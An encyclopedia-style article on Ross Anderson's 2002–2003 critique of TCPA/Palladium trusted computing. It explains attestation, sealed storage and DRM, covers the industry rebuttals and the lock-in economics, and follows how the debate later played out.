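# Ross Anderson's TCPA/Palladium FAQ and his competition-policy critique of trusted computing

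## What trusted computing was and how Anderson came to write about it

Trusted computing is a set of hardware and software techniques that let an outside party verify what software a computer is running, and make access to data depend on the result. An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), began work on a version for ordinary PCs in 1999. In June 2002 Microsoft disclosed a plan, code-named Palladium, to use such hardware in a future release of Windows. The companies presented trusted computing as a defence against viruses, fraud and data theft. Ross Anderson was one of the first people to criticise it publicly, and his "TCPA / Palladium FAQ" soon existed in a dozen translations.

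Anderson, who died in 2024, was a security engineer at the University of Cambridge and wrote a standard textbook in the field. He was also a founder of security economics, which uses economics to understand computer security and inform public policy (Beresford, 2024).

### "Snow White" on a PC

*Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2002) uses an example to explain the technology. Disney wants to sell a PC owner a download of "Snow White" and be sure that the owner cannot copy it. An ordinary PC cannot provide that assurance. The player software may be designed not to save a copy, but the owner can alter the player or run a debugging tool beside it, and a remote server cannot reliably detect either.

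Trusted computing starts with a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Pato (2002), in *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance*, a set of lecture slides from HP Labs, compares it to a smartcard built into one particular machine, with its own processor and memory that the rest of the PC cannot reach. When the PC starts, a small piece of start-up code runs first. Before handing over to the next piece of software, it computes that software's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit changes, and reports the hash to the chip. Each piece of software does the same for the next, up to the operating system, in a process called *measurement*. No program can delete a recorded hash until the machine restarts, so software cannot erase the evidence that it ran. The weak point is the first piece of start-up code, which nothing measures, so everybody who relies on the result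 has to trust whoever can rewrite that code.

In a process called *remote attestation*, Disney's server now requests a report of what the PC is running, and the chip returns a signed report of the hashes. *A Trusted Open Platform* (2003), by Microsoft's designers, describes Microsoft's version, called "Quote". Quote takes a string from the program identifying itself, joins it to that program's hash, and signs the result with a key belonging to the machine. The surrounding exchange must also guarantee that the report is fresh, since otherwise a PC could replay an old one.

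Disney's server can learn very little from a hash alone. It also needs certificates in which somebody vouches that a given value belongs to, say, version 1.2 of a certain manufacturer's start-up firmware. Seth Schoen, who was the staff technologist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, points out in *Trusted Computing* that the hash doesn't show whether the software is good or bad. The server makes that judgement by comparing the report with Disney's list of acceptable players and systems, and then sends the film or doesn't.

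If it sends the film, the data arrives encrypted, and *sealed storage* controls which program can get the key. In the Microsoft paper's account, a "Seal" operation bundles a secret with the hash of the program allowed to read it and encrypts the bundle under a key that exists only on that machine. "Unseal" decrypts the bundle, checks that nobody has tampered with it, and compares the stored hash with that of the program requesting the secret. If they match, the program gets the secret; otherwise it gets an error. The TCPA chip could tie a secret to the whole software configuration in the same way. If the owner replaces the approved player with a patched one that saves a copy, the encrypted film is still on the disk, but the patched player can't get the key because its hash is different. Copying the encrypted file to a friend's PC also fails, because that machine has a different key.

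While the film is playing, another program might still read the key and the decrypted pictures from the PC's memory. Many programs of the time ran with full administrator privileges, so the operating system could not reliably keep them apart. *Curtained memory* is a processor feature that closes off part of the memory from all other software, including the operating system. Microsoft also planned protected paths from the keyboard to the program and from the program to the screen.

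None of this stops the PC from running whatever its owner likes. *A Trusted Open Platform* states explicitly that any software may start up and run, and Schoen lists the contrary belief as the most common misconception about the design. The owner of an unapproved system loses the cooperation of others, and Anderson's point was that those others set the terms. The application's owner controls a server holding a policy file that defines which state counts as "trustworthy". The file can include conditions unrelated to copying, such as the viewer's country or a charge of one dollar per viewing.

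### The chip and Palladium

TCPA and Palladium were different things, though people confused the names from the start. TCPA was the consortium, which Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded in October 1999 and which had more than 180 members three years later. It produced a specification for the chip and for the measurements made at start-up. The chip worked with any operating system, and IBM researchers released free software for using it under Linux. The Trusted Computing Group's 332-page *TCPA Main Specification* (2002) warns that the chip "does not in itself convert a platform into a secure computing environment".

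Bekker (2002), in *Microsoft Unveils Palladium*, described Palladium as a Microsoft-only feature of the operating system that would work with separate security hardware. Levy (2002), in *The Big Secret*, the *Newsweek* article that revealed the project, traced it to a Microsoft manager's attempts in 1997 to calm Hollywood's fears about DVD copying. Windows and its device drivers ran to tens of millions of lines of code, too many for anyone to vouch for. So the designers left Windows alone and put a second, very small operating system, the "nexus", next to it behind a hardware barrier. Programs that handled secrets would run on the nexus, and everything else would run on Windows as before. This changes the "Snow White" story slightly, because Palladium could start the nexus from inside a running PC. The hash that mattered to Disney would therefore cover the nexus and the player, and could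 leave out Windows.

Palladium needed a chip to hold its keys, and its designers expected later versions of the TCPA chip to do this, while Intel and AMD would supply processors with curtained memory. In *Cryptography and Competition Policy*, Anderson complained that Microsoft had for a time pretended that Palladium and TCPA were unrelated. Early in 2003 Microsoft renamed Palladium the Next Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB), and that spring the consortium relaunched itself as the Trusted Computing Group (TCG). After these changes Anderson wrote "TC", which readers could expand as "trusted", "trustworthy" or "treacherous" computing.

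### A serial number and a Senate bill

Intel had already faced a public fight over identifying PCs. In January 1999 it announced that every Pentium III processor would carry a unique serial number. Gladman's *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (1999) explained that one machine instruction let software read the number and another blocked further reading until the processor was reset. The ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* records that privacy groups called for a boycott, with a parody of Intel's logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Intel offered to ship the feature switched off. IT World Canada reported that this did not satisfy the groups, because other software could quietly switch it on again, and that they asked the Federal Trade Commission to force a recall. Intel eventually withdrew the plan.

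Anderson saw the serial number as the first step in an older Intel programme to put the security chip's functions inside the main processor. By his account, the outcry led Intel to pause, set up a consortium and "seek safety in numbers". The dates fit, since TCPA followed the boycott by about nine months, but he inferred the motive and hedged it with "seems". The TCPA engineers did take the privacy complaint into account. Their chip could hold many pseudonymous identities and never signed data with a single fixed one, so two websites sharing records would not automatically recognise the same machine. EPIC, another privacy group, still considered the problems similar on its *Microsoft Palladium* page, because the design embedded unique machine identifiers.

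Anderson dates version 1.0 of the TCPA specification to 2000. That looks slightly early, since Bekker (2001), in *IBM, Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform*, reports that the consortium published it on 30 January 2001, and Pato's timeline gives February. Few people outside the industry noticed. In Bekker's article, an IBM architect suggested that information sellers such as Bloomberg might use the measurements to make sure that customers did not redistribute content, so control over copying was among the advertised uses from the start. IBM began selling ThinkPad laptops with a TCPA chip in May 2002. When the TCG took over a year later, Tech Monitor could still find no other company with products on the market.

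On 21 March 2002 Senator Fritz Hollings of South Carolina and five co-sponsors introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to make hardware of this general kind compulsory, the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002). It gave device makers, consumer groups and copyright owners twelve months to agree on a standard for protecting digital content. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission would write one. Once the rules took effect, within about three years of enactment, nobody could sell a "digital media device" without the standard technology in it. The definition covered any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, which includes every PC.

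Anderson wrote that Hollings was working to make TCPA itself mandatory, and he named the security chip "Fritz" in the senator's honour. Hollings's bill never mentions TCPA, and some of its clauses fit Anderson's account badly. It required any software in the standard to be based on open source code, and it preserved viewers' right to make home copies of broadcasts. Green (2002), a cryptography activist, conceded in the post *Ross's TCPA paper* that the bill did not name TCPA, but he was sure that the drafters had it in mind. He also noted that the heads of several TCPA companies had signed an open letter against mandatory copy protection in PCs. He thought they either did not know about their own firms' work or were opposing the mandate for show. Another explanation, to which Anderson later linked, is that Intel wanted industry to build copy protection without a law prescribing how. The bill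 failed.

### Anderson's texts, 2002 to 2003

The first of them was *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002), a paper he presented at a conference on the economics of open source software in Toulouse on 20 June 2002. Half the paper is about whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. Anderson argues that in a large program, the chance that the next test exposes a failure falls roughly as *K*/*t*, where *t* is the time already spent testing and *K* reflects the code's initial quality. Hiding the source might make each bug λ times harder for an attacker to find, but it also makes the defenders' own testing λ times less effective, so the two factors cancel. In the other half he attacks TCPA. He says in the acknowledgements that a colleague wanted two papers, but that he had promised the organisers a talk on TCPA and then stumbled on the testing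 result a week before.

The paper's two halves are connected. If openness makes no difference to security in the ideal case, the remaining question is what a "secure" system is supposed to do. For a platform vendor, Anderson wrote, security "means growing the market and crushing the competition". The paper was a warning to open source programmers and policymakers, and it seems to have been written in haste. It gives TCPA's "stated goal" as building copy protection into the PC. The FAQ, a few weeks later, gives it as "improved trust in the PC platform", which is much closer to the consortium's own charter.

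*The New York Times* covered the paper on the day of the talk. In *Fears of Misuse of Encryption System Are Voiced*, Markoff (2002) reported that Anderson saw TCPA as a smoke screen for established companies protecting their markets and feared it would make censorship easier. Markoff also reported that the EFF's board was divided, as some members hoped TCPA would protect against viruses. One member, the computer scientist David Farber, had sat on TCPA's advisory board and defended TCPA.

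Levy's *Newsweek* article was circulating by 23 June, three days after Toulouse. Anderson later claimed that his paper had made Microsoft bring the Palladium announcement forward by more than a month. He gives no source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the dates. Levy's article draws on interviews with several members of the Palladium team, and Microsoft had just told Markoff that it had not been able to review Anderson's paper.

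The FAQ followed on 26 June. Anderson announced it to a cryptography mailing list in *TCPA / Palladium FAQ* (Anderson, 2002), a message containing only a web address and his first name. He wrote the FAQ for the general public, and its second question asks what the technology does "in ordinary English". The early text was a draft, version 0.2. Version 1.0 probably dates from mid-July, because it describes a talk Anderson attended on 10 July, and the subject line of *Microsoft censors Newsweek* (Young, 2002) mentions a new version on the same day. Anderson added news at the bottom of the page for a year, then rewrote the whole FAQ in August 2003 as version 1.1, *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003). This version covers Microsoft's revised design and describes the chip as a passive recorder, whereas the earlier text described it as taking control of the machine.

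*Cryptography and Competition Policy*, also from 2003, was for economists and regulators. Anderson delivered a version as a lecture at Johns Hopkins University, and Springer published the paper in a 2004 volume. In it, he refers readers to the FAQ for censorship, national sovereignty and the fate of free software, and concentrates on whether the technology would lock in customers.

### Security for whom?

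Both the FAQ and the 2003 paper discuss the meaning of "trusted". Pato's slides give the industry's definition, in which a trusted platform does what is expected of it in the job it is meant for. Anderson preferred the US Department of Defense's usage, in which a trusted component is one that can break the security policy, so a trusted computer is one that can break its owner's security. A mail filter between a Secret and a Top Secret network is trusted in this sense because secrets leak if it fails. A component can be trusted without deserving it. Anderson's example of someone "trusted but not trustworthy" is a National Security Agency employee caught selling keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet.

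The industry's definition doesn't specify whose expectations matter. In the FAQ, Anderson answers the objection that PC security is surely a good thing by asking, "security for whom?" Schoen imagines a PC owner who keeps a private diary under sealed storage, so that a virus that steals the file or tampers with the editing program gets nothing readable. The same mechanism guards "Snow White", but there it protects the film against the PC's owner. There can be good reasons to restrict the owner. Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Europe, gave Anderson the example of a car's odometer, which the owner should not be able to wind back before a sale.

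## Would trusted computing hand control of a PC to others?

An odometer lock restricts a car's owner in one narrow way, and few honest owners would object. Anderson expected trusted computing's restrictions to spread much further. His argument starts from a weakness in copy protection.

### From a pirated song to a banned leaflet

However well a PC protects a song, its owner can record it with microphones next to the speakers and save it as an ordinary MP3. Once that file is on the internet, other people can play it without breaking any protection. The slogan for this problem at Microsoft Research was "break once, run everywhere". To stop it, a record company has to block the file on every machine that might play it, not just on the PC that leaked the song.

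Version 1.1 of the FAQ describes an industry proposal for controlling which devices can play a song. The seller hides a watermark in the recording, and approved players that detect it will not play the song without a certificate for that device. If a pirate tampers with a security chip and makes a transfer that looks lawful, the seller uses the leaked file to identify the PC it came from, a technique called *traitor tracing*. The PC's owner faces prosecution, though Anderson doubted this would work because pirates would use hacked PCs. Every track that has passed through the machine also goes on a blacklist, which all compliant players download from time to time.

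Anderson heard a talk on traitor tracing at Microsoft Research in July 2002. By his account, the speaker said the scheme would fail unless everyone used a trusted operating system. Anderson asked whether that meant getting rid of Linux, and the speaker replied that Linux users would have to be made to use "content screening".

A program that checks songs against a list can check any other file, by its content or by the serial number of the program that created it. Anderson gives a commercial example in which everyone in China uses the same pirated copy of Office. If trusted PCs only refused to run that copy, Chinese users would keep their ordinary PCs. Trusted PCs worldwide would therefore also refuse to open any document written with it, so its users could no longer exchange files with anyone else.

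Anderson expected censorship to follow "a step at a time". The police would first get an order against a pornographic picture of a child, or a manual on sabotaging railway signals, and then a litigant in a libel or copyright case would get one too. He imagined the Scientologists blacklisting the Fishman Affidavit, a court filing that contained some of their confidential teachings. Eventually a dictator's secret police would punish the author of a leaflet by deleting everything she ever wrote on that system, including her tax return and her children's birthday cards. A court could also order an electronic book "unpublished", whereas the authorities who caught William Tyndale could not recall the more than 50,000 copies of his English New Testament he had already printed.

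The technical step in this argument is sound, because software that can recognise a song can recognise a leaflet. The rest is a prediction about police, courts and governments. Schoen, who took the danger seriously, discusses Green's example of a program that receives from some authority a list of documents it may no longer display. He notes that this feature was not part of Microsoft's design, so its developers would have to build it into the program from the start or force it on users in an upgrade. Once it was there, owners could do almost nothing about it, because a program patched to ignore the list could no longer open their protected files.

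Anderson also argued that "whoever controls the TC infrastructure will acquire a huge amount of power". He compared this single point of control to making everyone use the same bank, accountant or lawyer. Owners could turn trusted computing off unless an administrator had made it compulsory, he wrote, but if they did, the chip would withhold the keys they needed to read their files and run their bank accounts. He predicted that by 2008 people might find the consequences of turning it off "simply intolerable".

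### The engineers' reply

The most detailed rebuttal was *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002), by David Safford, a researcher at IBM, which was already selling PCs with the chip. Safford gave his own views rather than IBM's, and had checked his statements on a machine that ran both Windows and Linux.

Safford accused Anderson of presenting speculation as fact. In the first FAQ, Anderson wrote that the chip checks each piece of start-up software and then executes it. Safford replied that the chip executes nothing. It answers requests from the PC and cannot stop a program from running. Anderson also wrote that the chip compares the PC's components with an approved list and its software with a list of revoked serial numbers. According to Safford, neither list existed in the specification or in any product. Somebody could create one, he said, but they could also do that on a computer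 without the chip.

Safford also insisted that TCPA was neither Palladium nor DRM, and that its purpose was to protect the owner's keys and encrypted files from outside attack. Linux Journal's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* explains that an intruder who breaks into an ordinary PC can copy an encryption key from the disk. The TCPA chip generates private keys internally and never releases them unencrypted, so a virus can't steal them even if it takes over the operating system. DRM needs much stronger hardware, because it has to withstand an owner who can open the case and attack the chip. TCPA's designers had not attempted this. The chip had no defences against measurement of its power use or timing, and the official target for its security evaluation left out physical tampering.

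IBM's PCs could not have given Disney the proof that Anderson described in the "Snow White" story. Disney's server could trust a signed report only if somebody, such as the manufacturer, had recorded a key that identified the chip as genuine. Safford writes that IBM had never recorded any of these keys, because no customer had asked it to.

Safford was right about what the chip did, and ThinkWiki's *TCPA/TCG* agrees that a TPM cannot by itself disable any part of a computer. He is less convincing about what the chip made possible. He thought DRM was "stupid", but he compared blaming the chip for it to banning encryption because terrorists use it. That comparison works for key storage, which owners use for their own purposes, but less well for remote attestation, where the other party decides what report to demand and how to act on it.

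Microsoft had a harder case to make, since Palladium included the memory protection and secure display that TCPA lacked. Peter Biddle, who had worked on Palladium since 1997, replied to critics on a cryptography mailing list in *Re: dangers of TCPA/palladium* (Biddle, 2002). He explained that Palladium took no part in starting the PC and that there was no master key. An online service could confirm that it was connected to a particular unmodified program but could not find out what else was running, so it couldn't turn owners away for having a rival's program open.

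Microsoft (2003) said in a July 2003 technical FAQ that applications, not the platform, would enforce policies. It said an application might demand a signed licence before it would run but could not stop other programs from running, and that nothing in NGSCB would delete or disable files. The company acknowledged that NGSCB "enables DRM-style policy enforcement".

Anderson answered in *Cryptography and Competition Policy* that control had only moved "upwards in the stack". If Media Player won't open a file, it hardly helps the user that Windows would have allowed it. He also found it hard to believe that Microsoft would tolerate software piracy in the long run, since it could act against pirates through Windows, through its applications, or by making licensed PCs reject files from unlicensed ones.

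Microsoft's answers did not deal with the leaked song either. Its FAQ says an attacker who extracted the keys from one chip would compromise only that machine. This is true of the keys, but a film taken from that machine would still play on every other PC. Biddle seems to have accepted this, since he wrote that Palladium was not designed to stop people distributing unencrypted information. If so, Palladium did not itself require blacklists. Record companies and film studios would have had to insist on them and the makers of popular players would have had to agree, or courts could have ordered them. Microsoft promised never to add a back door "voluntarily" and to resist any attempt to require one, but Anderson worried about orders that a company cannot refuse.

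### What Anderson corrected

The August 2003 rewrite of the FAQ took in some of this criticism.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2002) | Version 1.1 (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the PC | The chip "takes charge" and executes the software it has checked | The chip passively stores a hash of the machine's state |
| Approved and revoked lists | The chip checks them | The nexus, Palladium's small secure operating system, checks them |
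| Pirated software | Others can delete it remotely, and the owner cannot switch the check off | Remote deletion belonged to "the first version"; TC now locks unlicensed software out |
| Censorship | Police, then litigants, obtain orders against files | The same, with the secret police added |
| Source of power | Control of the "Fritz chips" | Control of the "TC infrastructure" |

Anderson presented the first of these changes as a change in the technology, writing that the chip had supervised the start-up process in the "initial version". Safford argued that it had never done so. Anderson also kept the lists, now checked by the nexus, although Microsoft had said a month earlier that anyone could write a program for the nexus without its approval. The censorship argument stayed because it had only ever required popular applications that enforced a list and owners who could not get around them,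 whether or not the chip was in charge.

The passage on national security changed more. In version 1.0, Anderson claimed that even with trusted computing turned off, the chip would still check whether the operating system's serial number was on the revocation list. He wrote that if Saddam Hussein was "stupid enough" to buy such PCs, the American government could list his Windows licences and shut the machines down at the start of a war. Saddam would have to find old copies of Windows 2000, switch to Linux, or isolate the chips without breaking them. This depended on the revocation list, which Safford said did not exist.

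Version 1.1 of the FAQ, which appeared after Saddam had fallen, left out both him and the unavoidable check. Anderson now repeated a scenario he had described at a symposium in Berlin, in which President Clinton in 2010 might have two red buttons on her desk, one to send missiles to China and one to turn off all the PCs in China. He asked which the Chinese would fear more. A heckler called out, "What about the button that turns off the PCs in Europe?" Anderson thought this only a slight exaggeration, but he no longer explained how the button would work. According to the FAQ, a PC must go online for approval after a significant change to its configuration, whereas Microsoft said that NGSCB needed no online connection. The remaining argument is that a government that runs on one foreign company's software can't easily replace it during a crisis, which was already true of Windows without a security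 chip.

### Proposals to keep the owner in charge

Schoen thought that curtained memory, protected input and output, and sealed storage would all help owners, and he objected only to the way attestation worked. At the time, some online banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser. Users of other browsers set them to impersonate Microsoft's, which the banks could not detect without attestation. Owners could withhold the attestation report, but the banks could then turn them away, so Schoen thought it unreasonable to call the technology harmless just because it was voluntary.

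Schoen's remedy was *owner override*. An owner who was physically present at the PC could have the chip sign a report describing whatever software the owner chose. A virus could not do this, so a bank could still discover that somebody had changed a customer's software without the customer's knowledge. A company would count as the owner of its office PCs and could still hold its employees to its rules. But game servers could no longer keep out cheats, and projects such as SETI@home, which spread a calculation over volunteers' PCs, could not rule out false results. Disney would again be unable to verify what software a customer was running. He thought these losses acceptable because PCs had never offered such assurances.

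Bill Arbaugh, a University of Maryland computer scientist, had done some of the research on secure start-up that Anderson credited as the origin of TCPA. Arbaugh (2002), in *The TCPA; What’s wrong; What’s right and what to do about*, called the specification "unacceptable" as it stood, but he wanted to repair it. He asked the consortium to let owners load their own root certificates, the starting points for deciding which software to trust, and to let them disable the chip completely. He also wanted full privacy, because the outside authority that issued a chip's pseudonyms could link them all to one machine, and could learn the owner's name by colluding with companies that held product registrations. Arbaugh admitted that solving this needed more research. He also asked for a technical workshop and cooperation with open source programmers.

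Safford welcomed the workshop but thought Arbaugh had misread the specification. IBM's chip held no root certificates, and owners could replace every key except the one that identified the chip. They could block access to that key or unplug the small circuit board that carried the chip. Biddle wrote that Palladium already met the requests about certificates and disabling.

Arbaugh's changes would have let owners decide what their PCs trusted, but Disney would still have decided for itself what to trust. He acknowledged that owners who used their own certificates might be unable to view protected content. Owner override answers Anderson's point about withheld keys only by making this kind of DRM unenforceable, so companies that wanted DRM had no reason to support it.

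The Trusted Computing Group drew up principles for using the chip. *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (Schoen 2004), a response to a draft of them, opens with a remark by Butler Lampson, who had worked on Palladium, that there can't be "any absolute notion of a secure system". The security writer Bruce Schneier praised the group's best-practice document. In *Trusted Computing Best Practices*, he quotes passages that require owners to opt in and that describe coercing people into using the TPM as inappropriate. The chip would still work for a bank that turned away customers with the wrong browser, even though the bank might be violating these principles.

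### What happened to the forecast

In May 2004 Microsoft executives confirmed that they were shelving NGSCB. CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs for it. A day later Mario Juarez, the product manager who had said this, declared the project "alive and kicking", according to eWeek's *Microsoft: Palladium Is Still Alive and Kicking* (2004). BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005) reported in April 2005 that Microsoft planned to put the first pieces of NGSCB into the next Windows. But IT World Canada found no NGSCB sessions on the final programme of that month's Windows hardware conference. Microsoft staff argued that it was there in another form, as support for the TPM and a feature called secure startup, which became part of BitLocker, the disk encryption in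 Windows Vista. By Microsoft's account, then, the original plan ended because of this reluctance to rewrite software rather than because of the protests.

BitLocker uses the TPM much as Safford said people would. Matthew Garrett's *A short introduction to TPMs* cites Windows as an example of sealed storage in use. A thief who tampers with the start-up software doesn't get the key to the disk. Windows 11 officially requires a TPM, so the chip has become standard on new Windows PCs. Anderson's forecast for 2008 did not come true because it relied on popular applications locking people's files to trusted hardware, and Microsoft never released the system those applications needed.

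Remote deletion did happen, though not through trusted computing. In 2009 a company that did not have the rights put George Orwell's "1984" and "Animal Farm" on sale in Amazon's Kindle store. In mid-July Amazon deleted the books from its customers' e-readers without warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell* (2009). Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old, found that the notes he had been making on "1984" for his summer homework were useless without the text, and he sued. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* quotes an apology in which Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles".

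The EFF wanted Amazon to disable its power to delete books permanently, but the settlement only limited the use of that power. According to TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009), Amazon agreed not to delete or change books on devices in the United States. The exceptions included cases where the customer agreed, asked for a refund or failed to pay, or where "a judicial or regulatory order" required it. The exception for orders is close to Anderson's prediction that courts would be able to unpublish electronic books. The Orwell case was much narrower. No court had ordered the deletion, and it affected only books that Amazon had sold, whereas Anderson's blacklist would have caught a file from any source.

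Amazon could do this without a TPM or remote attestation because it controlled the Kindle's software and the server that supplied the books. Anderson had recognised in the FAQ that Microsoft could already restrict Media Player by sending out a patch. He argued that trusted hardware would make such restrictions harder to escape. Early in 2003, for example, Microsoft announced emails that would vanish from the recipient's machine after 30 days. The first version used only software, and Anderson noted that recipients could defeat it by patching the program. With sealed storage, a patched program would not get the decryption key.

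Trusted hardware therefore matters most when owners resist the vendor's control by altering a program, disguising it or moving a file to another machine. If they leave the vendor's software unchanged, the vendor can delete a book or block a song with only an update and a server. Gawronski could have protected himself by backing up "1984" and his notes, but the Kindle's copy protection stood in the way, as the EFF complained. Trusted hardware would have made that protection harder to break.

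## Would it lock in customers and strengthen dominant vendors?

Protection that an owner can't break also keeps out rival companies, because their products need to read the owner's files or connect to the machine. *Cryptography and Competition Policy* is mostly about those rivals. Anderson expected trusted computing (TC) to make it much more expensive to leave a software supplier. He thought this helped explain why Microsoft, after years of neglecting security, was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

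### Ink cartridges and phone batteries

Printer makers were already using cryptography to keep customers. They sold printers cheaply and earned the money back on ink, but companies that refilled cartridges limited what printer makers could charge for it. In 1996 Xerox began putting chips in cartridges so that its printers could detect refilled or rival cartridges, and other makers followed. Anderson reports that a printer might then print at 300 dots per inch instead of 1200, or not work at all. Some phones would not charge another company's battery, and might turn up their radio transmitters to drain it faster. Motorola presented its battery check as a safety measure.

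Economists call this *tying*, which means making one product work only with another from the same supplier or an approved one. Each manufacturer had to design its own lock, and most of the early ones were easy to break. In the FAQ, Anderson adds that the cost put off most software companies. TC would give all of them a strong, ready-made lock, since the company that made an application would also run the server that decided which other programs could open its files.

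Anderson gives the example of someone who thinks of a better way to handle address books. In 2003 that person could write a program that read the half-dozen common formats, and would have millions of potential customers. With TC, the owners of those formats could encrypt the data and charge newcomers rent for access. European law allowed companies to take a competitor's product apart to make a compatible one, but Anderson points out that such laws mostly give "the right to try, not to succeed". Word and WordPerfect could each read the other's files, which would have been impossible if the files had been encrypted and the other company had not had the keys.

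### The cost of leaving

Anderson used a rule from the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian to estimate what such a lock would be worth. In an industry where customers are locked in, the present value of a company's customer base equals the total cost to those customers of switching to a competitor.

Let *S* be one customer's total cost of switching vendors, and *V* the present value of the current vendor's future profit from that customer. If *V* is greater than *S*, a rival can pay the customer's switching costs, win the customer and still gain *V* − *S*. If *V* is less than *S*, the vendor can raise its prices, because the customer would lose more by leaving than by paying. Prices therefore settle where *V* = *S*.

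This is exactly true only if the rival's product is as good and as cheap to supply. Otherwise some of the vendor's profit comes from having a better product. Customers must also know their switching costs, and the vendor must be able to set each customer's price accordingly. With a single list price, it will lose some customers who can leave easily and undercharge others who can't. Anderson acknowledged "some ifs and buts" but didn't list them.

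Anderson's main example is a law firm that wants to move from Microsoft Office to the free OpenOffice. The firm holds client documents that only named partners may open and that it needs to keep for six years in case somebody sues for malpractice. Under TC, the firm would need a signed digital certificate from each client giving permission to move that client's documents to OpenOffice. The figures below are invented, for a firm with 100 staff and 1,000 clients.

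| Cost of leaving Office (invented figures) | Before TC | With TC |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the new software | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Retraining staff, at $300 each | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Converting files and dealing with later incompatibilities | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Asking clients for permission, at $60 each | $0 | $60,000 |
| Keeping some old PCs running because 50 clients refuse | $0 | $40,000 |
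| **Total** | **$50,000** | **$150,000** |

If OpenOffice is just as good, Microsoft can charge the firm licence fees with a total present value of up to $50,000 before TC, or $500 per member of staff. With TC it can charge $1,500 per member of staff for the same product. The firm pays the increase, which its clients caused by restricting their documents.

Anderson concluded that if switching became twice as hard, the value of Microsoft's software business should double. That would require the average customer's switching costs to double, but they would hardly rise for a household with few protected files. Law firms also had good reasons to refuse restricted documents. Anderson asked what would happen if the named partners left or died, and noted that the other partners would share liability for advice they couldn't read. A firm that insisted on unrestricted copies would avoid the extra $100,000.

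### Who would profit

Anderson thought Microsoft would gain the most, through Office and Media Player rather than Windows. It might charge double for Office, or take a percentage of all music and film sales through Media Player. He quoted Bill Gates as saying that Microsoft had started with music and then realised that "e-mail and documents were far more interesting domains". Anderson thought this was about lock-in, because the market for Office was maturing and Office could grow faster than that market only by making it harder for customers to switch. A simpler explanation for Gates's remark is that companies will pay to keep their documents secret.

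Anderson mentions that Microsoft may also have had an antitrust motive. Its settlement with the US government required it to share information about its interfaces except where security was involved, which gave it a reason to describe everything as security. But Intel, AMD, IBM and Hewlett-Packard were also investing heavily in TC and faced no immediate antitrust threat.

Anderson thought competitors might be worse off if application and content companies decided which systems to accept, as Microsoft proposed. Suppose Disney sells a download of "Snow White" for Windows but not for Linux. Microsoft can say that this was Disney's decision. If an industry consortium certified systems, a Linux vendor could sue the consortium. Under Microsoft's proposal, the vendor would have to win approval from many separate content companies in different countries, and most of them would support Windows first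 because it had the most users.

Intel's motive was defensive. It already supplied most PC processors, so it could grow only if the PC market grew. It wanted the PC to be the centre of home entertainment, so if films and music needed DRM, PCs had to provide it. Intel used a strategy called *platform leadership*: it would set up a consortium, have the founders pool some patents, and publish a standard. Other companies could use the standard if they licensed any conflicting patents to the members for free. This had produced useful technologies such as USB, but it also stopped any other company from controlling an important part of the PC. Anderson compared it to the Roman practice of clearing trees and houses from the sides of roads.

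He was less sure that record companies and film studios would benefit. He believed that several years of easy CD copying had done little noticeable harm to sales, although economists disagreed about this. Some of the promised features would also work against the industry. One would let customers lend a protected song, with their own copy locked until its return. A large club could then pool its members' collections and play each CD far more often than the average of twice a year. File-sharing networks could also use attestation to shut out the fake clients that record companies ran to disrupt them. If Microsoft came to control distribution, it could take a share of the industry's revenue.

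In *‘Trusted Computing’ and Competition Policy*, a shorter version of the paper for computing professionals, Anderson wrote that the closest historical parallel he could find was the change from canals to railways. Anyone with a boat could carry freight on a canal, whereas a railway was much closer to a natural monopoly. Railways were hardly an economic disaster, but their abuses led some countries to nationalise them and others to pass antitrust laws.

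### Free software

Anderson also expected TC to undermine the General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux and many other free programs. The GPL lets anyone modify a program, but people who distribute a modified version must publish its source code. He said IBM and Hewlett-Packard were working on a version of Linux for TC and would pay a laboratory to evaluate it. Anyone could still modify the code, but the modified version would have no certificate and would not work with TC services. Anderson thought young programmers would be less willing to write free software if companies could take it over like this.

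Safford replied that TCPA certification of code was "pure invention". IBM was preparing to release its own TCPA code for Linux under the GPL. In the 2003 FAQ, the certificate no longer comes from the consortium and only has to be "acceptable to TCG". The rest of the claim is much the same.

Safford was right about the certificate, but the problem can arise without one. A server that accepts only known hashes will reject a modified program until somebody adds its hash to the list. The GPL would still protect the right to modify the program, but not the right to use the modified version with Disney's server. The prediction about programmers was wrong. Linux went on to run most web servers and, as part of Android, most smartphones.

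### When is tying harmful?

Two weeks after Anderson's Toulouse talk, Varian's *New York Times* column *New Chips Can Keep a Tight Rein on Consumers* (2002) argued that the harm from tying depends on how much competition there is for the main product. Suppose a printer maker expects to earn an extra $60 from each customer by blocking refills. Its competitors can expect the same, so they all cut printer prices to attract buyers, and most of the $60 goes back to customers. The switching-cost rule doesn't account for this because it measures the value of a company's existing customers and leaves out what the company spent to win them.

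Varian did not extend this defence to Palladium. A few companies dominated operating systems, music and films, and he thought partnerships between them "should be viewed with suspicion". The EFF similarly argued that companies in a competitive market would avoid attestation demands that annoyed their customers, but a dominant company would have less to fear from annoying them.

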